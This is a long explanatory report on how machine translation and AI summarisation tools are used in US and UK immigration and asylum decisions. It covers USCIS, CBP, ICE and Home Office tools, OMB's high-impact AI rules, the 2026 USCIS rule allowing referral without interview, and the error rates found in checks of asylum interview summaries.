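In 2019, ProPublica revealed an internal manual in which USCIS told officers how to read refugees' social media posts in other languages. USCIS called free online translation services such as Google's, Yahoo's and Bing's "the most efficient approach" and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid organisation, had obtained the manual through a public records request.

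The manual covers only refugees whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States. In 2017 the country admitted 1,679 of them, about 3 per cent of all refugees that year. USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether it used the procedure for anyone else or still used it.

The agency defended its review of public posts as common sense, and had said that information from social media would not "by itself" be grounds for refusing a refugee. That still allows a refusal based on a post and some other doubt. The post may even cause the other doubt, since an officer who has just read something alarming will probably ask harder questions and judge the answers less generously. Refugees could request a review of a refusal, but advocates told ProPublica that they usually learned little about why they had been refused.

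USCIS conceded in the manual that online services might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial writing, and left each officer to decide when to ask for an expert. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, pointed out that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to know when a post needs an expert.

ProPublica asked language professors to try Google Translate on casual tweets. An Urdu writer had said his parents spanked him a lot and loved him a lot. Google Translate produced "The beating is too big and the love is too windy," which an officer would at least recognize as a mistranslation. A satirical Persian tweet asked whose child lives in America, a joke about Iranian officials with relatives there. Google Translate produced "When will you taste America?", which an officer looking for threats could easily mistake for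 a threat. Current models would probably do better on both.

USCIS already had evidence from its own trials against relying on machine translation. A draft review of one pilot programme concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". Another review, from June 2016, found that two cases with possibly damaging posts needed a native Arabic speaker's knowledge and regional expertise.

### CBP Translate and CBP One

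In 2024, FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that a CBP official had said border agents used Google Translate with people entering and leaving the country. The tool converted speech to text, text to speech and video to text. CBP also has its own app, CBP Translate, for talking to people who have just arrived.

A traveller speaking with an officer through a translation tool can object when a question makes no sense, but has no such chance when the officer translates a social media post. But unless somebody saves the audio of the conversation, the file will contain only the officer's English notes. A judge may later compare those notes with the applicant's testimony, as in *Singh v. Bondi*, where the disputed record was a border interview.

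CBP Translate is easy to confuse with CBP One, the app migrants used to book appointments at official border crossings. Futurism's *Language Barrier*, which summarises a Guardian report, mistakenly calls CBP One the agency's translation app. By 2023, asylum seekers who arrived at the southern border without an appointment could be presumed ineligible for asylum. The government made an exception for people who could show that a language barrier had kept them from using the app.

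CBP One was available in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. *CBP One's obscene language errors create more barriers for asylum seekers*, a review by Lorenzo, Wagner and colleagues for Respond Crisis Translation, found that the Creole terms and conditions translated the "Customs" in "Customs and Border Protection" as *koutim*, which means social customs or traditions, instead of *ladwan*. Users had to answer several questions in English or Spanish before they could reach the Creole version.

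Nobody has established that software made the *koutim* error. Lorenzo and colleagues write only that CBP had "likely" used machine translation in the app. The English word has two meanings, so a program could well make this mistake, as could a careless person using a dictionary. The reviewers also found Creole and Russian fact sheets with no spaces between the words, which looks more like a copying or formatting error than a translation error.

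Back-translation would probably have missed the error, whoever made it, because *koutim* translates back into English as "customs", a problem similar to the one with *mi jefe*. Errors in an app like this can keep someone from getting an appointment or understanding the conditions, though they don't make an applicant look dishonest.

CBP One shut down on 20 January 2025, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. DHS had told the public almost nothing about the risks of the app's AI features. The department wrote that this information might be "law enforcement sensitive", although it had published a detailed privacy assessment of the same features a few months earlier.

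### ICE's real-time translation service

ICE's newest tool, Real-Time Language Translation Services, runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. DHS has to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, and its 2024 inventory described a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing for staff who talk to people who don't speak English. In January 2026, DHS still listed the service as "pre-deployment". In a July 2026 update, it changed the status to "deployed" and gave a start date of June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

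Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the new entry "is what a good disclosure looks like", because it names the supplier, the risks and ICE's steps to reduce them. But he said that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before that use appeared in the public inventory and, "intentionally or not", had hidden this from the public. A lawyer who found a strange sentence in a client's interview notes in October 2025 would have had no public information suggesting that software might have produced it.

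ICE officers question people about who they are, where they come from and how they entered the country. ICE does not decide asylum claims, but its officers' notes can reach the judge who does. ICE's 2026 budget includes $1.4 million in new funding for AI in its mobile translation app, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*.

### How a tool becomes "high-impact"

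DHS lists the ICE service as *high-impact*, a label that brings extra safeguards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the criteria. Under the rules of April 2025, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The classification works like this:

1. The agency checks a list of uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Translation is on the list if the person's responses are legally binding or if the conversation directly informs an agency decision or action.
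2. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing why the output is not really a principal basis for anything important.
3. The agency picks one of three labels. DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* gives them as "High-impact", "Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" and "Not high-impact".

The safeguards are compulsory only for tools with the first label. The agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its effects and have someone who did not help develop the tool review the assessment. It must then monitor the tool, train the people who use it, provide suitable human oversight and let users and the public give feedback. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies that had not met these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt, and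 an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

The right of appeal gives limited protection to an applicant whose interview was mistranslated. An agency may rely on its existing appeal process, and no safeguard on the list requires it to tell the applicant that software translated the interview or to keep a recording.

An outsider can't learn much from the inventory either. In OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), most questions about safeguards are multiple choice, including the one about whether people can contest the system's outcome. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses across the government. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of them and one in progress for 78, and said the question didn't apply to 34. They gave no answer for the other 317, but OMB requires answers only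 for deployed tools, and many of these may not be in use yet.

The rules that applied in 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the label "rights-impacting" and differed in several ways that matter for translation:

| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Live translation on the list | If it directly informs a decision and no competent interpreter is present | If it directly informs a decision |
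| Influence needed for the presumption | Controls or significantly influences the outcome | Is a principal basis for the decision |
| Right to choose a human instead | Where practicable | Only the chance to opt out of a pilot, when possible |
| Automation bias | Defined | Not defined |

The first change adds more conversations to the list, because an interpreter's presence no longer excludes them. The second makes it easier for an agency to argue that a tool does not belong on the list. The third is probably the most serious loss for applicants, because under the old rules a person who distrusted the app might have been able to insist on an interpreter.

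### "Not used alone" and "a human reviews the output"

DHS at first presumed that all its AI uses related to immigration affected people's rights, but then withdrew that classification from many of them, according to Just Security. It ultimately classified only 39 of its 158 active uses in 2024 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. It left out ICE's real-time translation tool, seemingly in part because ICE would not use it "alone" for materials vital to someone's rights or benefits. It also left out ICE software that translates and extracts information from emails and mobile phones, because a human reviews the output.

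DHS still uses similar reasoning. In its January 2026 inventory, it listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it determined were not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that, for most of those 46, DHS argued that the technology only plays a supporting role.

Some limit of this kind is reasonable. If every program used in immigration work counted as high-impact, DHS would have to assess an appointment calendar as thoroughly as facial recognition, and would probably assess both badly. Other evidence can also make a translation error harmless. If the software gets a man's birthplace wrong, an officer who has his passport can copy the right town from it.

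The museum experiment suggests that human review is reassuring only if the reviewer can read the original. Under OMB's current rules, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so having a reviewer should not by itself rule out that label. In phone searches, software may translate thousands of messages, and an investigator will read closely only those that look relevant in English. If a mistranslation makes an important message look trivial, the investigator may never open it.

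"Not used alone" is even weaker when applied to an interview. An officer may have a passport, a database record and a country report, but none of them contains the applicant's own explanation of why he left. If the officer gets that explanation only through the software, any decision that depends on it also depends on the translation, whatever else is in the file. Just Security also points out that "a principal basis", read literally, must be an important factor but need not be the main one.

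An omission in translation can also determine the outcome of a case. In expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure, the law requires officers to refer anyone who expresses a fear of persecution to an asylum officer. Suppose a Pashto speaker says he is afraid to go home and the tool outputs "I do not want to go home." The officer writes down that he would prefer to stay in the United States and doesn't refer him. Someone reviewing the file later would not see that the decision was based on a translation, because the file would not mention his fear.

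DHS now classifies ICE's translation service as high-impact. If this is the tool DHS described in 2024, the new label is hard to reconcile with its earlier position. The change in OMB's rules does little to explain the new label, since the 2024 list already included live translation without a competent interpreter. Either ICE started using the tool for more important conversations, or the first classification was wrong.

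### What the inventory can miss

An inventory of AI tools may not include an officer's use of Google Translate in a browser. According to the questions and answers accompanying DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the department excluded free or off-the-shelf products that it used unmodified for "routine productive tasks", such as word processing. Translating a conversation about why someone fled is not a routine task in any ordinary sense, but DHS itself decided which tasks counted as routine.

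OMB's later instructions contain no such exclusion. They let agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, and the closest to translation is making virtual meetings or interviews more accessible. An agency might stretch that to cover translated captions, but it must still list any high-impact use individually. A border agent's use of Google Translate to question someone should therefore now have its own entry.

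Agencies may not follow the instructions. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In the July 2026 update, ICE relabelled its licence plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, as a pilot without giving a reason, and deleted the information about its safeguards, as FedScoop reports. ICE could presumably do the same with the entry for the translation service.

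### English as the official language

On 1 March 2025, while OMB was rewriting its AI rules, President Trump signed an order that made English the official language of the United States. The order revoked Executive Order 13166, signed in 2000, which had required federal agencies to plan how people with limited English could get meaningful access to their services. It let agency heads decide whether to keep offering services in other languages.

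In July 2025, the Justice Department followed with guidance that urged agencies to cut nonessential multilingual services. It also encouraged the responsible use of AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with people who have limited English. This does not conflict with OMB's rules if an agency saves money on signs and general notices, but OMB presumes these tools to be high-impact when they are used in an interview that informs a decision.

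The federal government already had a stricter standard in health care. A 2024 rule required providers with federal funding to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. This standard is much clearer than "a human reviews the output" because it specifies what the human must be able to do.

ICE's public statements on language access probably reflect the change. In one, ICE promises language services in accordance with Executive Order 13166 and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes. In another, presumably later, ICE cites only "applicable law and policy". In both, ICE promises meaningful access and "quality language assistance services". Applicants still have a constitutional right to a fair hearing, but a lawyer who objects that an officer used an app instead of an interpreter can no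 longer cite Executive Order 13166.

### What officers would do without these tools

Speed is the best argument for translation software. If a Border Patrol agent finds a group in the desert at night and one of them is ill, the agent needs to know at once what is wrong and whether anyone is missing. An app can answer in seconds, while finding an interpreter for the right language may take much longer. The translation may contain mistakes, but without it the agent would have to rely on gestures. In a detention centre, an officer without an app might ask another detainee to interpret, which is a bad way to learn sensitive information, such as that someone was raped or is an informer's brother.

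Interpreters are also scarce, but this is a limited reason to use translation tools, because the languages with the fewest interpreters, such as K'iche', are often ones that the tools translate badly or not at all. The tools are most reliable in languages like Spanish, for which agencies can find interpreters most easily.

Cost is a weaker reason for using translation software, at least at ICE. Its deportation branch spent $4.5 million on professional interpreting, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, according to an ICE fact sheet (2025). That is less than 0.1 per cent of the agency's budget. However, use of the professional language line rose 13 per cent in a year, and requests for written translation and audio transcription rose 57 per cent. Software could do the less important parts of this work, such as picking out the documents a translator should read.

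An officer could reasonably start a conversation with the app and call an interpreter as soon as the person talks about fear, family or the reasons for leaving. If no interpreter is available, the officer can save the audio and write on the form that they used an app to interpret, which would take perhaps a minute. A lawyer who doubted a sentence a year later would then know that software had translated it and could ask a Pashto speaker to listen to the original.

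## The US rule of July 2026 that allows referral without an interview

Until the summer of 2026, almost everyone who applied to USCIS for asylum could expect an interview with an officer about the written application. On 28 July, the agency published *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026), an interim final rule, which is a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule allows an officer to send a case to immigration court after reading only the file. Although the rule isn't about translation, it can remove the interview, where applicants were most likely to discover that the English in their files was wrong.

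### What an officer can decide from the papers

The rule covers *affirmative* applicants, who apply to USCIS on their own initiative and not as a defence against deportation. An officer may refer them without an interview on any of four grounds:

- The law bars them from applying, usually because they applied more than a year after arriving.
- The law bars them from receiving asylum, for example because of a serious crime.
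- The officer thinks they do not merit asylum as a matter of discretion.
- The claim fails on its merits.

USCIS still interviews people before it grants or denies asylum, so a referral is the only decision an officer can make from the papers alone. The agency says the rule affects only people with no lawful basis to remain in the country, and not anyone whose interview was already scheduled.

Human Rights First's *Guidance Regarding Asylum Office Interim Final Rule Of July 28, 2026* (2026) explains that a referred applicant may receive a referral notice together with a Notice to Appear, the document that places a person in deportation proceedings.

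In December 2025, 444,724 of the roughly 1.43 million pending applications were filed after the one-year deadline or gave no arrival date. USCIS expects it may also refer about 132,000 new applicants a year without an interview. Neither figure includes people whose claims an officer might reject on the merits, because the agency has no estimate for them.

### The interview as a check on the form

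In 1994 the government considered making these interviews optional and decided against it. An interview usually lasted one to three hours, and the regulations required the officer to draw out all the relevant information. Immigration Equality (2026), a legal services organisation that is suing over the new rule, describes the routine in its complaint, drawing partly on USCIS training materials. The officer asked how the applicant had prepared the form, whether he knew what was in it, and whether it was true. The officer then went through the form, wrote in corrections, and let the applicant explain any inconsistencies. At the end, the officer confirmed the corrections and both of them signed.

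USCIS has not changed how it conducts the interviews it still holds, and applicants who need an interpreter must still bring one. Under the interview regulations, arriving without a competent interpreter can count as failing to appear.

This was an imperfect way to catch translation errors. A friend might interpret badly, and an officer might not read every sentence of a long statement aloud. The Afghan woman's interviews did not expose the change from "I" to "we" in her statement. But an interview did bring together the English form, the applicant and someone who spoke both languages. HIAS, a refugee organisation that has joined the lawsuit, says in its *Statement on New Lawsuit Challenging Interim Final Rule on Asylum Referrals* (2026) that an interview can be an applicant's only opportunity to explain the danger to an asylum officer "in their own words". For an applicant who speaks no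 English, it may be the only time anyone at the agency hears the account in the applicant's own language.

### "Because" becomes "when"

Suppose the Pashto-speaking farmer from the first section dictates his story into an app. He says, "They beat me because my brother was a soldier," and the app writes, "They beat me when my brother was a soldier." "Because" in Pashto is *dzəka che*, and *che* alone can mean "when", so the software only has to miss one short word to make this error. The English is fluent and contradicts nothing else in the file, but it omits the reason for the beating. The farmer has to prove that a protected ground, such as a political opinion his attackers attributed to him, was a central reason.

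| Stage | Who supplies the interpreter | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the form | The applicant, if anyone | He cannot read the English and misses the error | The same |
| Waiting for a decision | The applicant, if anyone | He may send corrections but doesn't know he needs to | The same, though USCIS may ask him in writing for more evidence |
| USCIS interview | The applicant | The officer asks why the men beat him | There may be no interview |
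| Referral letter | The applicant, if anyone | It gives the reason for referral and assesses his credibility | It gives the reason but need not assess his credibility |
| Immigration court | The court | A second chance to explain, if the judge hears him | A first chance to explain, if the judge hears him |

Under the old procedure, the interview would probably have made up for the error. The officer had a duty to draw out the facts and would have asked why the men attacked the applicant. His answer would have supplied the missing reason, even if nobody noticed the wrong word. Under the new rule, an officer may read only that strangers beat him while his brother was in the army, with nothing to connect the two. USCIS says that it may begin referring claims in which the feared persecution has no connection to a protected ground, and as translated, this claim appears to be one of them.

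A written request for evidence could give the applicant a chance to correct a translation error, but USCIS does not have to send one and expects to send fewer to people who applied after the rule took effect. He would also need the request translated, and he would have to answer in English. If he used the same app for both, it could repeat the error.

No referral under the rule is known to have resulted from a translation error, so this risk is inferred from the procedure. The rule is only a few months old, asylum files are confidential, and applicants can't report an error they never learn about.

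The rule could help some applicants by leaving officials with fewer versions of a story to compare. If the Afghan woman had not been interviewed, there would have been no interview notes for her statement to contradict. But the contradiction could still have appeared later, when she testified in court and a government lawyer questioned her about the statement.

### A wrong date can look like a missed deadline

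An error in the date of arrival could affect a case before an officer reads the file. USCIS says it could scan applications electronically for the date of last entry, the filing date and the results of security checks, to find cases that might not need an interview. An officer would then review the file.

An Eritrean or Ethiopian applicant who arrived in March 2025 and applied that December would be well within the one-year deadline. But March 2025 falls in 2017 in the Ethiopian calendar. If a helper or an app copies "2017" onto the form without converting it, the person appears to have applied more than eight years after arriving. A passport stamp or a government entry record would expose the mistake, but someone who crossed the border unnoticed may have neither.

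The agency knows that some applications look late at first only because the entry date is blank or incorrect. Its figures for late applications in the past five years include such cases, but it does not say how many, or how many of those mistakes came to light in interviews. Before the rule, an officer had to give the applicant a chance to address the deadline "in an interview". The officer must still give that chance, but it no longer has to be in person.

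Translation errors could also suggest a bar to asylum where none exists. The form asks about membership in paramilitary and guerrilla groups, and about any part the applicant played in harming others. USCIS once gave its trainees the example of a Guatemalan whose "civil patrol" was translated as "military". Under the rule, such an applicant might have to explain that word to an officer without an interview.

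### A fresh hearing, or none

The government's main answer to such worries is that the immigration judge considers the claim *de novo*, from the beginning and without deferring to the officer. If USCIS wrongly refers someone who had a good excuse for applying late, they can present it in court. The immigration courts have long supplied and paid for interpreters at hearings, which is better than applicants having to bring a friend. However, court interpreters do not normally check earlier documents.

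But the judge might not hold a full hearing. In a footnote, USCIS cites *Matter of H-A-A-V-*, a 2025 decision of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges. Under that decision, a judge may reject an application without a full evidentiary hearing if the facts alleged in it, viewed in the light most favourable to the applicant, would not qualify him for protection.

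That standard should protect people whose papers merely contain a contradiction, but it does much less for the farmer. A judge could accept every word of "They beat me when my brother was a soldier" and still find no protected reason for the beating. The woman whose father was translated as "my boss" would have the same problem. A judge who readily accepts the English as true has less reason to ask about it.

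Immigration Equality argues that many people whom USCIS refers without an interview will never get any hearing. It also points out that people in deportation proceedings are much more likely to be in detention, where it is harder to reach lawyers and translators. Carlos, for example, depended on a tablet to fill in his form. USCIS acknowledges that referred applicants may come to ICE's attention sooner.

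### The government's reasons

The number of pending affirmative asylum applications rose from about 413,000 in 2021 to over 1.4 million in 2025, and the average processing time reached 7.3 years. USCIS argues that interviewing people it will refer anyway duplicates the judge's work and delays applicants with strong claims. It also wants people it considers dangerous to reach court sooner, and notes that judges can grant forms of protection that its officers cannot.

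Faster processing can also make translation errors easier to trace. After seven years, the phone used to dictate the original statement may be gone, and a relative who typed the form may not remember which app they used. It is less clear how much time the rule saves, because referred cases go to the immigration courts, which had more than 2.3 million asylum applications pending in June 2026, according to Immigration Equality.

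USCIS also says that testimony rarely helps people overcome the one-year deadline. As evidence, it reports that 77 per cent of the late applications filed in the past five fiscal years and referred after an interview failed because of the deadline. This is weak evidence that interviews seldom matter, because it leaves out the applications USCIS granted. The same table lists 14,254 grants and 16,870 referrals, so about 46 per cent of the late-looking applications that were either granted or referred succeeded. This doesn't prove that the interviews made the difference. Some of these applicants probably had an excuse that was obvious from the papers, or a lawful status that would still entitle them to an interview, and most applications from those years are still pending.

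The agency considered a 30-minute interview instead, which would have been long enough to ask the farmer why the men beat him. It rejected the idea because even a short interview needs scheduling, an officer's time and interpreter support. It also rejected stricter checks for incomplete forms, saying they might shut out vulnerable people with literacy or language difficulties. These people are also the most likely to file a form in English they have not understood.

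USCIS admits that it may refer some people to whom it could have granted asylum, but expects this to be rare because an officer still reviews every file and can always interview the applicant. This is a reasonable safeguard against gaps that an officer can see, but a fluent mistranslation gives the officer no reason to schedule an interview.

### MALDEF's objections

In a comment submitted on the 28 September deadline, the Latino civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) asked the government to withdraw the rule. It argues that the government had no authority to make these changes by interim final rule, to apply them to unaccompanied children, or to let officers judge credibility from a paper application alone. It also expects the rule to lead to violations of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

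The objection about credibility is the most relevant to translation. Credibility is not one of the rule's four grounds for referral, but an officer who disbelieves an applicant could presumably find that the claim fails on its merits. Under the REAL ID Act, even a minor inconsistency can count against an applicant's credibility. If an officer noticed one between two translated documents, he could not ask the applicant which words were originally used, because there would be no interview.

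Officers previously had to assess credibility in every referral letter. USCIS says it dropped the requirement so that officers need not write about credibility when it played no part in the decision. MALDEF points out that the new regulation goes further by requiring the assessment only for denials. An officer could refer someone for lack of credibility and leave the assessment out of the letter. The officer must still state the basis for the referral, but perhaps not which sentences contradicted each other.

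MALDEF also notes that the rule contains no formal guidance on when an officer should offer an interview, and that the promise to keep interviewing people with lawful status appears only in the explanatory text, not in the regulation.

### The lawsuit

Immigration Equality, HIAS and two other legal services organisations challenged the rule in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 19 August 2026. They argue that the government should have invited comments before the rule took effect, that the rule is arbitrary, and that it violates the asylum statute and the special protections for unaccompanied children.

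Part of the dispute is about a sentence in the statute that says the "initial interview or hearing" on an application "shall commence" within 45 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. USCIS reads this as a timetable for any interview or hearing the government chooses to offer, while Immigration Equality reads it as a guarantee of one. The government could reply that a hearing in immigration court would satisfy even that guarantee, but this reply is weaker if the judge can dispose of the claim without a hearing.

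The plaintiffs also object that the rule applies to people who filed while the form's instructions still promised an interview. Someone who submitted a rough machine translation in 2023 may have expected to explain it in person. USCIS says these people can add to their applications at any time before a decision, and that it might remind them with a notice on the web. When the rule took effect, the agency had not decided how to notify them.

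The plaintiffs asked the court on 24 August to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to *Immigration Equality et al. v. Mullin*, a page by CGRS, one of the legal teams behind the case. Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews* reports that the government responded that legal service providers lack standing, the kind of direct injury that entitles a party to sue. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a decision on whether the rule is lawful. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026, and the rule appears to remain in force.

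## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

British Home Office officials who decide asylum claims may now start from a computer-written summary of the claimant's interview. Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that the Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) had gone into operation the day before. The tool works from an English transcript and does no translating. If the claimant needed an interpreter, the transcript is already a translation, and the summary adds another step between the claimant's words and the decision.

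### From the interview to the summary

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion by three barristers, which the group, a British digital rights organisation, commissioned. With the Home Office's own descriptions, it gives this sequence:

1. The claimant answers questions in person or by video, in a language he understands, often through an interpreter.
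2. Someone types up the English. The transcript can exceed 50 pages. It is not always complete: a University of Birmingham pilot study notes that claimants sometimes get only the caseworker's notes. The Home Office is also introducing transcription technology, but has not made clear how much of it is AI.
3. A large language model reads the transcript and writes a short new text, following instructions that the Home Office refuses to publish.
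4. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, uses the summary to learn or recall the case, and must also read all the evidence.
5. The caseworker grants or refuses asylum in writing. The claimant can have the transcript and the recording, but not the summary.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, reports that the Home Office uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, through Microsoft's cloud service, to summarise asylum interviews. The Home Office has publicly said only that it uses a large language model. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so the tool's mistakes are poor evidence of how newer models would perform.

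A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), answers caseworkers' questions by searching and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country. A wrong answer about a claimant's country could make a true account look unlikely, even though the tool doesn't process the claimant's words. In its pilot, users said that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries. However, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. By August 2026 the Home Office had stopped testing it, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

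### How a summary can hide an interpreting error or add one

Suppose the Pashto-speaking farmer applies in Britain. He says that his *kākā*, his father's brother, threatened him, and that his *māmā*, his mother's brother, hid him. The interpreter says "uncle" both times. Sixty questions later, the officer asks about the uncle who hid him, and the farmer mentions that this man is his mother's brother. Someone who reads the whole transcript can work out that there were two uncles. A model that leaves out the later answer may write, "His uncle threatened him and later hid him," which looks like a contradiction to the caseworker. The software introduced this error, although the interpreter made it easier to make by using "uncle" for both men.

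A summary can also remove the signs of bad interpreting. A full transcript shows some of the signs that USCIS taught its trainees to notice, such as a reply that doesn't fit the question. It also shows when an officer had to ask a question three times, or when a claimant complained that the interpreter spoke another dialect. A model summarising the claim may leave these signs out because they aren't facts about persecution.

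These invented examples show where each kind of error would be visible:

| Error | Recording | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interpreter changes "I" to "we" | Correct in Pashto | Wrong | Wrong |
| The interpreter makes a slip and the claimant corrects it later | Both versions | Both versions | Perhaps only the slip |
| The model merges two uncles | Correct | Correct, if read closely | Wrong |

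The barristers cite research in which language models gave more weight to the beginning and end of long texts and had trouble with ambiguity and implied meaning. Claimants often correct themselves in the middle of an interview, and may do so only by implication ("no, that was the other man").

Because the transcript and the summary are both in English, a caseworker can check one against the other without knowing Pashto, which is not possible with a translation. The obstacle is time, because the pilot version gave no references to the transcript and checking one sentence could mean searching 50 pages. Question numbers beside each statement would solve most of this problem. They would not help with the type of error in the first row of the table, where the summary accurately repeats a wrong transcript, because only someone who understands the recording can find it.

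### Why a correction may not reach the summary

The farmer's lawyer might go through the transcript with a Pashto speaker, find that "we" should be "I", and write to the Home Office. But the tool summarises the transcript, and the letter is a separate document. The summary will still contain "we" if the caseworker produced it before the letter arrived or never enters the letter into the tool.

The Home Office's published evaluation of the tool describes no step for rerunning it after a correction. A caseworker who reads everything will find the letter and should rely on it. But one who read the summary first will already think the man fled with others, and may take the letter as a change of story. Adding accepted corrections to the transcript and producing a new, dated summary would avoid this problem.

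The lawyer can't ask for this without knowing that there is a summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes an August 2026 letter in which Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote that asylum seekers are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. The Home Office had earlier told Parliament that it does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

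A lawyer reading the refusal letter has some chance of finding an error that the model added. If the official writes that one uncle both threatened and hid the farmer, the lawyer can point to the answer in the transcript that shows otherwise. An omission is harder to notice, because the letter won't discuss the missing fact, and the lawyer may assume that the official read it and thought it unimportant.

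### The pilot's 9 and 23 per cent

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first trial and 45 in the second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The evaluation doesn't give the number of summaries or separate invented facts from missing ones. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the errors were distributed by language, nationality or case complexity.

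The 9 per cent figure is the software's error rate. Specialists read the summaries before caseworkers did, which should have meant that far fewer bad ones reached caseworkers. All the pilot's other results therefore come from caseworkers using summaries that an expert had already approved. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, Norris did not mention having specialists check them first. He referred to the duty to read all the evidence, existing quality checks, and plans for evaluation and feedback.

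The other well-known figure is that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office surveyed caseworkers after each trial but left out the second survey, which received six replies. The first received 26, so the 23 per cent probably represents six of those 26 caseworkers. Even if those who replied were typical, the true share could be from about 11 to 42 per cent. The figure also measures confidence rather than accuracy, and the museum visitors who followed misleading translations did not become significantly less confident.

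### The 203 summaries checked since the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, but gives no result for the other 19. Summaries that failed, or that a checker flagged, went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The 56 may be the 45 failures plus 11 flagged summaries, which would still leave eight without a stated result.

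The published percentages have different denominators:

| Figure | Share of what | Who judged or estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | All pilot summaries (number unpublished) | Specialists, before use |
| 23% | Probably 26 survey replies | Caseworkers |
| 22% | 203 live summaries, of which 45 failed | Specialists, first review |
| 15% | The same 203, of which 30 failed | Specialists, second review |
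| 0.3% | About 70,000 cases, against 203 checks | Open Rights Group |

The live error rates are higher than the pilot's, as Open Rights Group says, but the Home Office changed the test between the two. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or had missing information. Since the rollout, it fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't by itself cause a failure.

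A summary that omits a man's torture could therefore pass if the specialist still thinks it useful for getting to know the case. Under the pilot's definition, the live failure rate might be higher than 22 per cent, or lower if many of the 45 summaries failed because they were unhelpful but contained no factual mistakes. We therefore can't tell from the two rates whether the tool has got worse, but the Home Office's specialists rejected a substantial share of the live summaries they checked.

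It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203. Open Rights Group calls the checks dip sampling, which means looking at a few files out of many. If the specialists chose at random, the failure rate across all summaries would probably be between 17 and 28 per cent on the first review, or between 11 and 20 per cent counting only failures on the second. If they concentrated on long or complicated interviews, the overall rate could be lower.

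The 0.3 per cent figure is also an estimate. Open Rights Group describes it as the share of all summaries that specialists checked, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The group instead used an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The tool came into use only at the end of April, so it would be better to count three months, or about 52,500 cases, which gives 0.4 per cent. Caseworkers may also not have made summaries for many of those cases, which would raise the share further.

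A random sample of 203 is about equally informative whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small share does not make the failure rate unreliable. It does mean that nearly every summary went to a caseworker without a specialist having read it. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was anywhere near 15 per cent, caseworkers must have either missed most of the bad summaries or failed to report them.

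None of these figures links failed summaries to interpreting or to the interview language. The checks probably could not have found interpreting errors anyway, because a specialist comparing the summary with the English transcript will mark the summary as consistent if it repeats a mistake in the transcript. The sample is also too small to divide by language. If 20 of the 203 interviews were in Pashto and none of those summaries failed, the true failure rate for Pashto could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

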